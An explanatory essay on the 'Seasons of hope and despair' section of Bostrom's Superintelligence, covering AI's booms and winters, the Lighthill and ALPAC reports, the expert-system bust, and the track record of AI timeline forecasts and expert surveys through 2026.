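# Bostrom's "Seasons of hope and despair": AI's booms, its winters and what failed predictions show

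## What Bostrom's chapter says about AI's booms and setbacks

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a field of research in the 1950s, and enthusiasm for it has since risen and collapsed more than once. Bostrom (2014) tells that history in a few pages of *Superintelligence* headed "Seasons of hope and despair". Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford when the book came out. The book is about how people might build superintelligence, meaning machines that far exceed human intelligence in almost every area, and whether anyone could keep such machines under control.

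People draw two conclusions from AI's record of disappointment. The first is that nobody should be confident about when advanced AI will arrive, because experts have been so wrong about dates. The second is that there is no need to worry about its dangers, because the predicted machines never arrive. Bostrom broadly accepts the first and rejects the second, but he makes almost none of this argument in the historical pages.

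Bostrom's first chapter opens with the long-run growth of the world economy, then covers the record of predictions about AI in a short section called "Great expectations". "Seasons of hope and despair" comes next and takes up about eight pages in the paperback. After it come a survey of what AI could do at the time and a section called "Opinions about the future of machine intelligence". "Seasons" is a narrative that includes a technical explanation. It makes no claim about how far off human-level AI is or whether it is dangerous. Those claims are in the sections before and after it.

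### Dartmouth and the microworlds

Bostrom's account starts with a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, in 1956. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), the organisers' request for funding, proposed a two-month study by ten men, though Bostrom says the workshop lasted six weeks. The four signatories were the Dartmouth mathematician John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories. They worked from the conjecture that people can in principle describe any feature of intelligence so exactly that a machine could simulate it. They hoped to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves.

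Bostrom calls this a "brash beginning". McCarthy and colleagues were ambitious, but they expected only "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems from one summer's work. Even so, the meeting has come to stand for early overconfidence, and *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines it as one of five predictions.

McCarthy later called the following years the "Look, Ma, no hands!" era. Sceptics would say that no machine could ever do some particular thing, and researchers would answer by building a small program that did a limited version of it in a "microworld", a small, simplified domain. The Logic Theorist, for example, proved most of the theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. One of its proofs was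 more elegant than the original, and its work refuted the claim that computers could only handle numbers. Other programs solved first-year calculus problems, IQ-test-style visual puzzles, and simple algebra problems stated in words. A trembling robot named Shakey used logical reasoning to plan its movements, and ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist.

SHRDLU, the purest microworld on Bostrom's list, moved a simulated arm among simulated blocks and answered typed questions about them in English. Bostrom dates it to the mid-1970s, but the work he cites for it appeared in 1972. The slip matters a little because it places one of the best-known successes of the first boom in the years when, by his own account, the boom was ending.

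### Why the demonstrations did not scale

A demonstration in a microworld shows that a machine can do a task in principle, but not whether the same method will work on larger problems, and often it did not. One reason, the one Bostrom explains at length, is the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially as a problem gets larger.

His example is a program that looks for proofs by brute force. Take a deduction system with five axioms and one rule of inference, and let the program try every possible sequence of lines. With five choices per line, a five-line proof means checking 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences, which is nothing for a computer. Six lines means 15,625 and seven means 78,125, still easy. One might guess that a 50-line proof takes ten times as much work as a five-line one. In fact it takes 5⁵⁰ checks, or about 8.9 × 10³⁴. A computer that checked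 a billion billion sequences every second would need nearly three billion years. (Bostrom's count is a simplification, and a generous one. In a real system a line can also follow from earlier lines, so the choices multiply as the proof gets longer.)

Faster hardware barely helps with this. A machine a thousand times faster can find proofs only about four lines longer. A method that uses the structure of the problem to avoid most of the search helps more. Bostrom names heuristic search, planning and flexible abstract representations as the abilities that early systems mostly lacked.

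Chess shows how much computation such a method can save. In *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1987) describes the alpha-beta heuristic, which he had found in 1956. The program keeps track of what each player can already secure by other moves, and it drops a line of play as soon as one of them would have had reason to avoid it. If the program also tries the best moves first, it examines only about the square root of the number of final positions it would otherwise examine. Alpha-beta is for two-player games and does not carry over to proofs, but a saving of the same size would reduce 5⁵⁰ sequences to 5²⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, which the imaginary computer from the last example would get through in under a second.

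In the same notes, though, McCarthy rejects the presumption that combinatorial explosion is the main limit on AI programs. He thought the difficulty was "epistemological" rather than "heuristic". Nobody yet knew how to characterise the information that a person in a given situation can get and use, so programs lacked the vocabulary to express common sense, however fast they searched.

This disagreement is about emphasis, and Bostrom's account can accommodate it. He calls the explosion one reason among several, and adds that early programs handled uncertainty badly, had little data, and ran on machines with severely limited memory and speed. He also blames symbolic representations that were "brittle and ungrounded". They were brittle because a single slightly wrong assumption could make a program produce nonsense, and ungrounded because the symbols had no connection to the things they stood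 for. That complaint is close to McCarthy's. The proof example best fits theorem-proving, where the rules are complete and only the search is hard. McCarthy's diagnosis seems better for language, or for a robot among everyday objects, because nobody could write down the rules in those cases.

McCarthy and colleagues had already noted the problem in 1955, when they remarked that trying all possible answers in order is inefficient and wanted a theory of how complex a calculation is. They also thought the major obstacle was people's inability to write programs that took full advantage of the machines, rather than the machines' capacity. They had no sense of how long the remedy would take.

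By the mid-1970s, more people were aware of these limits and realised that many projects could never deliver what their builders had promised. Bostrom says this brought on the first "AI winter", a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall after expectations are disappointed. He gives no figures for the drop in funding and names no funder whose decision started it.

### The second boom, the second winter and the thaw

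A new AI spring began in the early 1980s, when the Japanese government and industry launched the Fifth-Generation Computer Systems Project. The project aimed to overtake everyone else by building massively parallel computers as a platform for AI. Western governments and business leaders were fascinated by Japan's post-war growth and eager to copy whatever lay behind it, and when Japan put large sums into AI, several other countries did the same.

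The typical product of these years was the expert system, a program that draws conclusions from rules taken from human specialists. Developers built hundreds of them. Bostrom says the small ones were of little benefit, while the large ones were expensive to develop, check and keep up to date. It also made little sense to buy a separate computer just to run one program. By the late 1980s this boom had also ended. The Fifth-Generation Project and its American and European counterparts missed their objectives. Private investors began to avoid any venture with "artificial intelligence" in its name, and even academics came to find the label embarrassing.

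Bostrom sums up the mood of the second winter by quoting an unnamed critic, who complained that AI's history had consisted "always of very limited success in particular areas", followed at once by failure to reach the broader goals. Bostrom identifies the source only in an endnote, as a 1987 work by Schwartz, very probably the Jack Schwartz to whom McCarthy addressed his notes. According to the endnote, Schwartz was describing a sceptical view that he found in the writings of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and persistent critic of AI. The judgement that a critic could "justifiably" say this at that point is Bostrom's own.

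Technical work continued throughout, and the second AI winter gradually ended in the 1990s. Bostrom credits new techniques that offered an alternative to the older style of AI, in which programmers wrote symbols and logical rules by hand. Neural networks, loosely modelled on the brain, could learn from examples without anyone first defining the categories. Damage to part of a network usually made its performance only a little worse, whereas a rule-based program might have crashed. Genetic algorithms mutated and recombined a population of candidate solutions and kept the better ones for the next round.

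The dates in Bostrom's endnotes suggest that technical progress in AI did not follow the field's booms and winters, which reflected money and reputation. The revival of neural networks depended on backpropagation, an algorithm for training networks with several layers. Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho described the basic method in 1969, during the first boom. Paul Werbos suggested applying it to neural networks in 1974, around the time the first winter set in. It became widely known only after 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their work on it, shortly before the second winter.

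Bostrom notes that genetic algorithms, one of the newer methods, often succumb to the combinatorial explosion too. He sees all these techniques as shortcuts towards one ideal, an agent that assigns a probability to every possible state of the world, updates those probabilities correctly on each new observation, and always takes the action with the best expected result. No physical computer could run such an agent. Even a world consisting only of a screen with a million pixels, each either on or off, would have 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states, more than all the computations that anyone expects ever to take place in the observable universe. On this view, AI progresses through better approximations of the ideal, and the combinatorial explosion that stopped the early theorem provers never goes away entirely.

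### The inferences on either side

"Great expectations" contains Bostrom's best-known remark about AI forecasts. He writes that when computers were new, in the 1940s, people often expected human-level machines in about twenty years, and that the expected date has since receded by one year per year. His support for this is weaker than his confident phrasing suggests. He illustrates the early forecasts with two optimistic statements from the 1960s, by Herbert Simon and Minsky, and cites a survey and a review of past predictions for the receding date.

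He also explains why twenty years is such a popular forecast. It is near enough to get attention, and far enough away that a string of breakthroughs nobody can yet picture might have happened by then. Shorter forecasts are easier to check against the present, because a technology that will change the world within five or ten years is usually already in limited use, and one that will do so within fifteen probably exists as a laboratory prototype. Twenty years may also be about as long as a typical forecaster has left to work, which limits the embarrassment of being wrong.

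Bostrom argues that none of this shows that AI is impossible or will never come. Progress was slow mainly because the technical difficulties were greater than the pioneers foresaw, which leaves open how great they are and how many remain. In an endnote he allows that the failed forecasts may mean AI researchers know less about timelines than they think, but he adds that this "could cut both ways", since they may overestimate the time needed as well as underestimate it. In another endnote he points out that most of the famous sceptics did not deny that AI could become powerful. John Searle was attacking a theory of the mind. John Lucas and Roger Penrose denied that a conventional computer could do everything a human mathematician can, which is a much narrower claim. Dreyfus, the exception, disputed what existing methods would achieve in practice, but he seems to have been open to the possibility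 that new ones would go further.

Bostrom is more troubled that the pioneers expected human-level machines soon yet mostly gave no thought to what would come after. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at every intellectual task designs a still better machine, and the process repeats. Bostrom thinks this would carry risks to human survival, and that even a moderately small probability of it would justify studying it with the utmost seriousness. The Dartmouth proposal supports his complaint. McCarthy and colleagues listed self-improvement among their seven topics and thought that a truly intelligent machine would probably engage in it, but none of the seven concerns safety. Bostrom lists the exceptions: Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote about the danger in 1960, Good did so by 1970, and Minsky by 1984.

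In "Opinions about the future of machine intelligence", Bostrom reports surveys from his own time that asked experts about human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. He finds that AI researchers have a weak record of prediction. They were sometimes surprised by how simple a solution was, as with chess, and people who said machines would "never" do something have repeatedly been wrong. But practitioners more typically underestimated how hard it is to make a system work reliably in the real world, and overrated their own favourite technique.

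This record seems to be his reason for thinking that the surveyed experts put too little probability on late dates. A one-in-ten chance that HLMI still does not exist in 2075, or even in 2100, seems too low to him, assuming that science continues without major disruption. His general advice, again in an endnote, is to respond to evidence of overconfidence by taking a wider range of dates seriously. Refusing to give probabilities would only hide the problem, because people still have to act on some expectation about the future. Uncertainty about whether the estimates are too early or too late should widen the range in both directions, but the only specific change he proposes to the survey's dates is towards later ones.

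Bostrom draws a deliberately weak conclusion from the surveys, that HLMI has a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century and a non-trivial chance of arriving considerably sooner or much later. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, Brundage (2015) called this treatment "clear and level-headed". The rest of the book relies on no stronger forecast, and Bostrom says in the preface that his argument does not depend on a breakthrough being close or on anyone being able to predict one precisely. He argues against what he calls the "null hypothesis", the view that people can reasonably ignore the prospect of superintelligence for now. Brundage observed that newspaper articles opposing such worries often cited the limits of existing AI, which misses the point if making superintelligent systems safe takes decades of preparation.

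## What historians have found about the booms and the winters

Hardly anyone disputes the AI winter of the late 1980s, but Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, denies that the one Bostrom places in the mid-1970s happened at all (*There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, Communications of the ACM). The usual account of the 1970s winter relies on three events: an American report on machine translation in 1966, a British report on AI in 1973, and tighter rules on the American military's research money. Each did some damage, but it is doubtful that together they amounted to a winter for the whole field.

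### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

The American report, ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), came from a committee that advised the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, which were paying for machine translation. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee. A year earlier, Pierce (1965) had written in a committee text that no machine had produced a useful translation of general scientific text without human help, and that none would do so soon.

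Hutchins (1996) explains in *ALPAC* that the committee argued mostly from cost. The government had more translators than it needed. Readers took about twice as long over raw machine output as over a good human translation, so the human translator was cheaper for any document with more than twenty readers. The committee also printed recent machine output beside sentences from a 1954 demonstration. The older sentences read better because the 1954 system only had to handle a small, restricted set, which is the microworld problem again. Pierce took this as a reason to spend more on basic research. He asked for computational linguistics on a reasonably large scale because "miniature models of language" had proved deceptive.

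According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years. But projects at Harvard, Michigan and Washington had stopped before it appeared, and one at Texas continued until 1975. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that "the bloom is now off the rose." The committee seems to have completed a decline that had already begun in one branch of the field.

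The British report covered much more. Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside AI, wrote the survey that opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) after two months of reading and correspondence. He wrote it for the Science Research Council, which funded British university science. He accepted the case for practical automation and for computer models of the brain and mind, but saw little case for the work meant to connect the two, such as building robots and programming general problem-solving. He singled out the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of disappointment, and Bostrom explained the same obstacle at length four decades later. Lighthill also noticed that respected scientists were still making big predictions. In 1972 they were writing to him about an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines beyond human intelligence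 by 2000.

Lighthill's survey was less independent than it looked. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) uses Lighthill's papers to show that the council gave him a preliminary steer, which the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls quite a strong one. Haigh goes further and says the survey's purpose was to justify taking money away from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. John McCarthy complained in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill referred to many authors but to no specific papers. The survey harmed the field in Britain, where the loss of confidence lasted almost a decade.

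In the United States the money came from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which had supported AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon on easy terms. Technology's Stories repeats the familiar account that ARPA began to cut funding around 1970, when it saw that the pioneers could not keep their promises. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) gives a different account. Congress, worried during the Vietnam War about military influence on universities, restricted the Pentagon to research with a direct military use. (The Council dates this to 1969, while Haigh describes a law of 1973.) ARPA began to demand interim reports and tangible results, but its AI funding for the three big laboratories did not "even diminish much". Robotics lost funding, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute, which had built the robot Shakey.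 The Council gives no yearly figures for that decade and relied largely on published accounts and interviews with leaders of AI research centres, though those leaders would have had good reason to remember a cut.

Haigh's own evidence includes the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, after what should have been the worst years of the winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. In Google's count of words in books, the phrase "artificial intelligence" stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, the supposed golden age, and then became steadily more common through the 1970s. Haigh suggests that a few elite laboratories lost their informally agreed contracts, and that their members went on to give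 the keynotes and write the memoirs.

These counts measure interest and cannot show what happened to funding, because a student without a grant adds as much to SIGART's membership as a laboratory head with millions. Some of the growth must also come from the expansion of computer science, although the comparison with the ACM allows for part of that. The word count includes the several books that attacked AI. Neither measure is much help in understanding Britain, where the clearest cuts happened.

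Still, a full winter requires both funding and interest to fall, and interest was rising. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, called the years from roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" because the promise of applications sustained overall funding. The evidence fits a few local collapses, in American machine translation, British AI and some robotics, while the field as a whole grew. Confidence fell more widely. Danny Hillis, who arrived at MIT's AI laboratory as a freshman in 1974, remembered it as being in "explosive growth". When he returned as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and the simple demonstrations had turned out to be nothing more than demonstrations.

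### How the 1980s boom worked and why it ended

The expert-system boom began with a promise to replace scarce and expensive specialists. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor and the idea's main promoter, insisted that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a highly skilled professional.

The standard example used to show that expert systems saved money was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It turned a customer's requirements for a computer into a configuration that the factory could build, and its first release had 480 rules. DEC boasted of saving more than $40 million a year. Haigh notes in a later column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, that this was the company's own figure and covered both XCON and a related system. Histories often credit the savings to a single program.

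Governments then made the boom much larger. Feigenbaum campaigned to present Japan's Fifth Generation project as a threat to American computing, after Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in televisions and motorcycles. Britain started the Alvey programme and Europe started ESPRIT. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, with $1 billion planned over ten years and three showpieces: a self-driving land vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. The plan assumed that existing methods would work on a large scale once the hardware improved, although the methods that worked in microworlds had failed on larger problems.

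According to the National Research Council, federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $252 million in 1986. Growth then slowed, but spending had not yet fallen by 1988, when it reached $274 million.

Some people in the field expected trouble. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel, later published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). He asked the audience to imagine that within five years Strategic Computing collapsed because its vehicles would not drive, the Fifth Generation came to nothing, every startup failed, big companies lost interest, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter".

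McDermott did not think this scenario very likely, "nor even a milder version of it", though people often remember it as a prophecy. He offered it as a worst case so that researchers would discipline themselves and educate the public. Roger Schank, also of Yale, was gloomier and more specific. He said big companies were setting up AI groups with people who had barely worked in AI. He expected the groups to disappoint and the companies' presidents to then complain to senior officials at the Defense Department. Ron Ohlander of DARPA told the same audience that government funding was likely to continue.

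Much of the worst case came true, at about the predicted time. DARPA abandoned the land vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned towards high-performance computing. Cheaper general-purpose workstations ruined the market for the expensive machines that ran Lisp, the main AI programming language. But some firms survived, and the National Research Council cites a 1997 estimate that more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use.

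Haigh attributes the collapse mostly to upkeep. Companies had bought expert systems to save on experts, then found they needed new experts to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems and their rules. If the savings were anywhere near $40 million, DEC could easily afford the staff. But most companies had no problem as large as configuring every computer DEC sold, and a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages. A small change in knowledge or practice could also make a program obsolete.

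Like expert systems, relational databases began as a bold academic idea with impressive prototypes, and startups close to universities sold them. Yet database companies such as Oracle became enormous, so hype and university startups do not by themselves produce a crash. Database software did a job that nearly every company needed done, whereas each expert system needed its own rules and people to keep them correct.

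### What the optimists and the doubters said

Some of the best-known promises about AI sound worse when quoted than they do in the original. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied the history for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, went back to many of the sources. He found that optimism about human-level AI was strongest between 1956 and 1973, whereas the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow commercial products. Most enthusiasts for expert systems were not predicting human-level machines, so the two booms were not two failed predictions of the same thing.

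The most famous forecast is Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser notes that Simon then discussed comparative advantage, the economic principle that people keep the jobs in which machines outperform them least. Simon expected humans to remain in rough physical work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level machine intelligence.

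This seems too generous. Comparative advantage explains why people might still have jobs when machines can do everything, so it softens Simon's forecast about employment but not his forecast about capability. In another passage from 1960, which Haigh quotes, Simon expected machines to have the technical capability to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years, which was wrong in any context.

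In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article is unreliable in other ways too. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described the robot Shakey as nearly ready to explore the moon, when it could barely manage a straight corridor. Without the *Life* quotation, Minsky looks less reckless but still far too optimistic, because he wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

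I. J. Good, an optimist, guessed in 1962 that machines would be able to take over the most difficult problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he estimated that an "ultraintelligent machine" would arrive in about 1994, give or take ten years. If the two descriptions mean roughly the same thing, he had postponed his expected date by sixteen years.

Some of the doubters at the time had excellent credentials. Claude Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, argued at a 1961 event that computers worked very differently from brains and that tasks such as recognising patterns might need a new kind of machine. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Pierce, the future chairman of ALPAC, also spoke at the 1961 event. McCarthy told him that his general picture was almost completely false, and Minsky offered bets on what an IBM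 computer of the day would eventually read. Pierce asked whether he would live long enough to see it.

The most detailed criticism was *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1965 for the RAND Corporation, a think tank. Muehlhauser had expected to side with the AI researchers who dismissed it, but after reading it he concluded that Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons.

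Muehlhauser thinks that with fewer than 15 hours of study he might well have believed the optimists, and that with more than 40 he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce. This is a guess, because he admits he can't set aside what he knows about what happened next. Most early AI papers contain no forecast, and the optimists had more reason to publish one. A history based on published forecasts will therefore make the field look more confident than it was.

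### The present boom

Haigh ended his series in 2025 with *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*. He finds that much has stayed the same, including the hype and the demand for the fastest computers. But AI's funding now comes from investors, where it once came mostly from governments. Large technology companies use neural networks throughout their products, whereas the older systems rarely left the laboratory. Neural networks learn from data, so they avoid the expense of maintaining handwritten rules, which caused expert systems to fail.

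Haigh was scathing about what chatbots could do. He took the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about a car and two goats behind three doors, and wrote six versions in which the usual advice to switch doors no longer helped. ChatGPT recommended switching every time, and Haigh concluded that it was faking its reasoning. Far more capable models have since replaced the model he tested, so his test is poor evidence about AI in late 2026.

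Haigh's argument about money does not depend on the test. He thinks investors "will surely be disappointed" even if the technology lives up to its promises. Railways transformed the United States, but overexcited investors paid for far too many of them. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. By the time Haigh wrote, its sales and profits had grown, but it was no longer among the fifty most valuable companies. These cases show that a technology can succeed while its investors lose money. But "surely" is too strong, and Haigh's own example of Oracle is evidence against it.

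The reverse happened in the second winter, when technical work continued without much money or attention. Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* that attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. In 1988 Judea Pearl published his book on Bayesian networks, which let programs reason with probabilities and update them as evidence arrived. By about 1992 statistical methods had displaced rules written by hand in much of language processing, and by the end of the decade an ordinary home computer could transcribe continuous speech. Lighthill had written in 1972 that machine recognition of handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach", but in 1996 a neural network from Bell Labs went into commercial machines that read the handwritten digits on cheques.

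Haigh thinks the loss of faith in the old methods helped, because it made room for new ones. But it also made grants harder to get and left fewer openings for young researchers. Some of the best work had other sponsors and went by other names. IBM, for example, paid for its speech research because it hoped to sell mainframes, and did not call it AI.

A fall in investment might do more technical damage now, because training a large model takes far more money than Pearl needed to work out Bayesian networks. Haigh cites reports that training GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, cost more than $100 million, and that developers expected each next-generation model to cost over $1 billion.

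## What collected forecasts and expert surveys show

Simon's and Minsky's forecasts are famous because they were so wrong, which makes them a poor guide to what people in general expected. Collecting as many forecasts as possible, or asking a large group the same question, gives a fairer picture. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) took the first approach in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, using a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950 that two researchers had assembled for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI.

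Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% probability, he used that year. But AI Impacts, a research group that later cleaned up the data, points out in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could end up 50 years apart, although the two speakers probably expect much the same thing.

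The predicted dates varied wildly, and gaps of fifty years were common. Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 of the forecasts as expert, and 21 of those (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the date of the forecast. So did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts (39%). They called this weak evidence that experts prefer such dates, and were more troubled that expert and non-expert forecasts looked so alike.

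Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", named by Kevin Kelly of *Wired* in 2007, which holds that people forecast AI for around the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. In the 55 cases where they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 forecasts fell within five years of the expected death, on either side. If the law were true, older people should also give clearly shorter horizons, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and horizon (r = −0.017).

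### The misread column

The finding about experts came from a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the public data had no column separating experts from non-experts. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the two researchers had apparently used a column recording how each person had arrived at the forecast. One of its eight possible entries was "expert authority", which seems to have covered both experts who trusted their own intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. Exactly 62 forecasts had that label. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was the mistake.

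Some of the classifications were odd. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, who wrote the unreliable *Life* article about Shakey, counted as an expert. I. J. Good and four others appeared in both groups.

Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by the forecasters' line of work. He separated researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), who try to build a general-purpose intelligence, from other AI researchers, most of whom work on narrower problems. He also widened the band of horizons to 10 to 25 years.

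| Group | Horizon of 10 to 25 years | Horizon over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong still saw a tendency towards 10 to 25 years in every group except the last. But ordinary AI researchers were almost as likely to put human-level AI more than 75 years away. The groups are also small. AI Impacts lists only 13 AGI researchers in its version of the data, so 54% is probably seven people.

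The correction doesn't affect Armstrong and Sotala's other reason for distrusting expert dates. According to research on expertise, people become good at judgements when they quickly learn whether they were right. Nobody who forecasts human-level AI decades ahead gets such quick feedback. An expert may know far more than a layperson about how AI works and still have no practice at this kind of forecasting.

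### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala also looked at 15 forecasts that had already failed. These had time horizons similar to the rest, so Armstrong and Sotala concluded that newer forecasts might well suffer from the same biases. But a forecast can fail only once its date has passed. By 2012, a 1965 forecast of AI within 20 years had failed, while a 1965 forecast of AI in 60 years still had until 2025. The failed forecasts therefore had to be ones with shorter horizons, regardless of the forecasters' skill. And since nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, every forecast whose date had passed was a failure, which left no successes for comparison.

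Forecasts that human-level AI will arrive soon are also more likely to get into a database. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers prefer alarming books. People optimistic about a field are more likely to join it. How researchers collect forecasts can add to the bias. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether, by 2029, a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for human in conversation. The original dataset recorded Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction and left out Kapor's "no".

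AI Impacts tried to measure the bias in public statements by comparing them with surveys of similar people. The surveys gave later dates in about half the cases and roughly the same dates in the others, and the group estimated the total effect at less than a decade. That is too small to explain all the short forecasts, but large enough to affect the claim that everyone puts AI twenty years away.

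The sample is also narrow. AI Impacts cut the 95 forecasts to 65 by removing duplicates and other doubtful entries, and Muehlhauser sorted those 65 by source. About 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists from the 1990s, or people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. For the years from 1971 to 1992, which include the whole expert-system boom, the collection contains only three individual forecasts, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolate the growth of computing power.

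Bostrom's remark that the expected arrival date recedes by one year per year means that the forecast horizon stays constant. The cleaned data fit this loosely. AI Impacts found only a weak correlation (0.13) between when people made a forecast and how far ahead they looked. But the median horizon was 30 years, not 20, and the six earliest forecasts all had horizons shorter than the median, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Most of the other forecasts were made within twenty years of one another, which is too short a period to establish what people "always" say.

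### What researchers answer when asked

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they also reach people who don't want to publish a forecast. In the earliest survey Muehlhauser found, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated when computers would reach adult human level. Only 27% said within 20 years, while 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. This was two years after *Life* printed the forecast that Minsky disowned. Most of the field seems to have been much more cautious than its famous quotations suggest, though 59% of respondents still chose a range that had ended by 2022.

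Muehlhauser knew of no other such survey until 2005. Bostrom's chapter draws on one conducted in 2012 and 2013, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Bostrom's combined medians for HLMI were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected to the sample. Of the 170 people who answered, 72 had attended an AGI conference, and only 29 came from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors. AGI researchers tend to give earlier dates, so the medians may be earlier than AI researchers in general would give.

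Later surveys went to much larger groups of published researchers. The largest with published dates here is Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), with answers collected in 2023. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a far harder standard than Bostrom's HLMI. Even so, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. In the survey a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060.

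*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the newest large expert survey. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as an affordable system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars, said 2047.

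| Survey | Respondents | What machines must do | 50% date | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | match adult human intelligence | 1992–2022 (middle answer) | 20–50 years |
| 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom | 170 people, many from AGI | do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 | about 27 years |
| 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) | machine-learning researchers | do every or almost every human task | 2060 | 41 years |
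| 2022, Grace and colleagues | AI researchers | do every task better and more cheaply | 2060 | 38 years |
| 2023, Grace and colleagues | AI researchers | same | 2047 | 24 years |
| 2026, Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts | beat top professionals at non-physical work | 2050 (if before 2100) | 24 years |

These dates moved later in the 2010s and then earlier, rather than receding by one year per year. But the questions and respondents also changed, so only comparisons within one series are safe. For example, *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey of people who had also taken part in a 2016 survey. Their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, yet several of their forecasts for nearer milestones had become earlier. The group was small enough that the change in the combined date could be chance. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, the date for the same question moved 13 years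 earlier, probably in part because ChatGPT came out between them.

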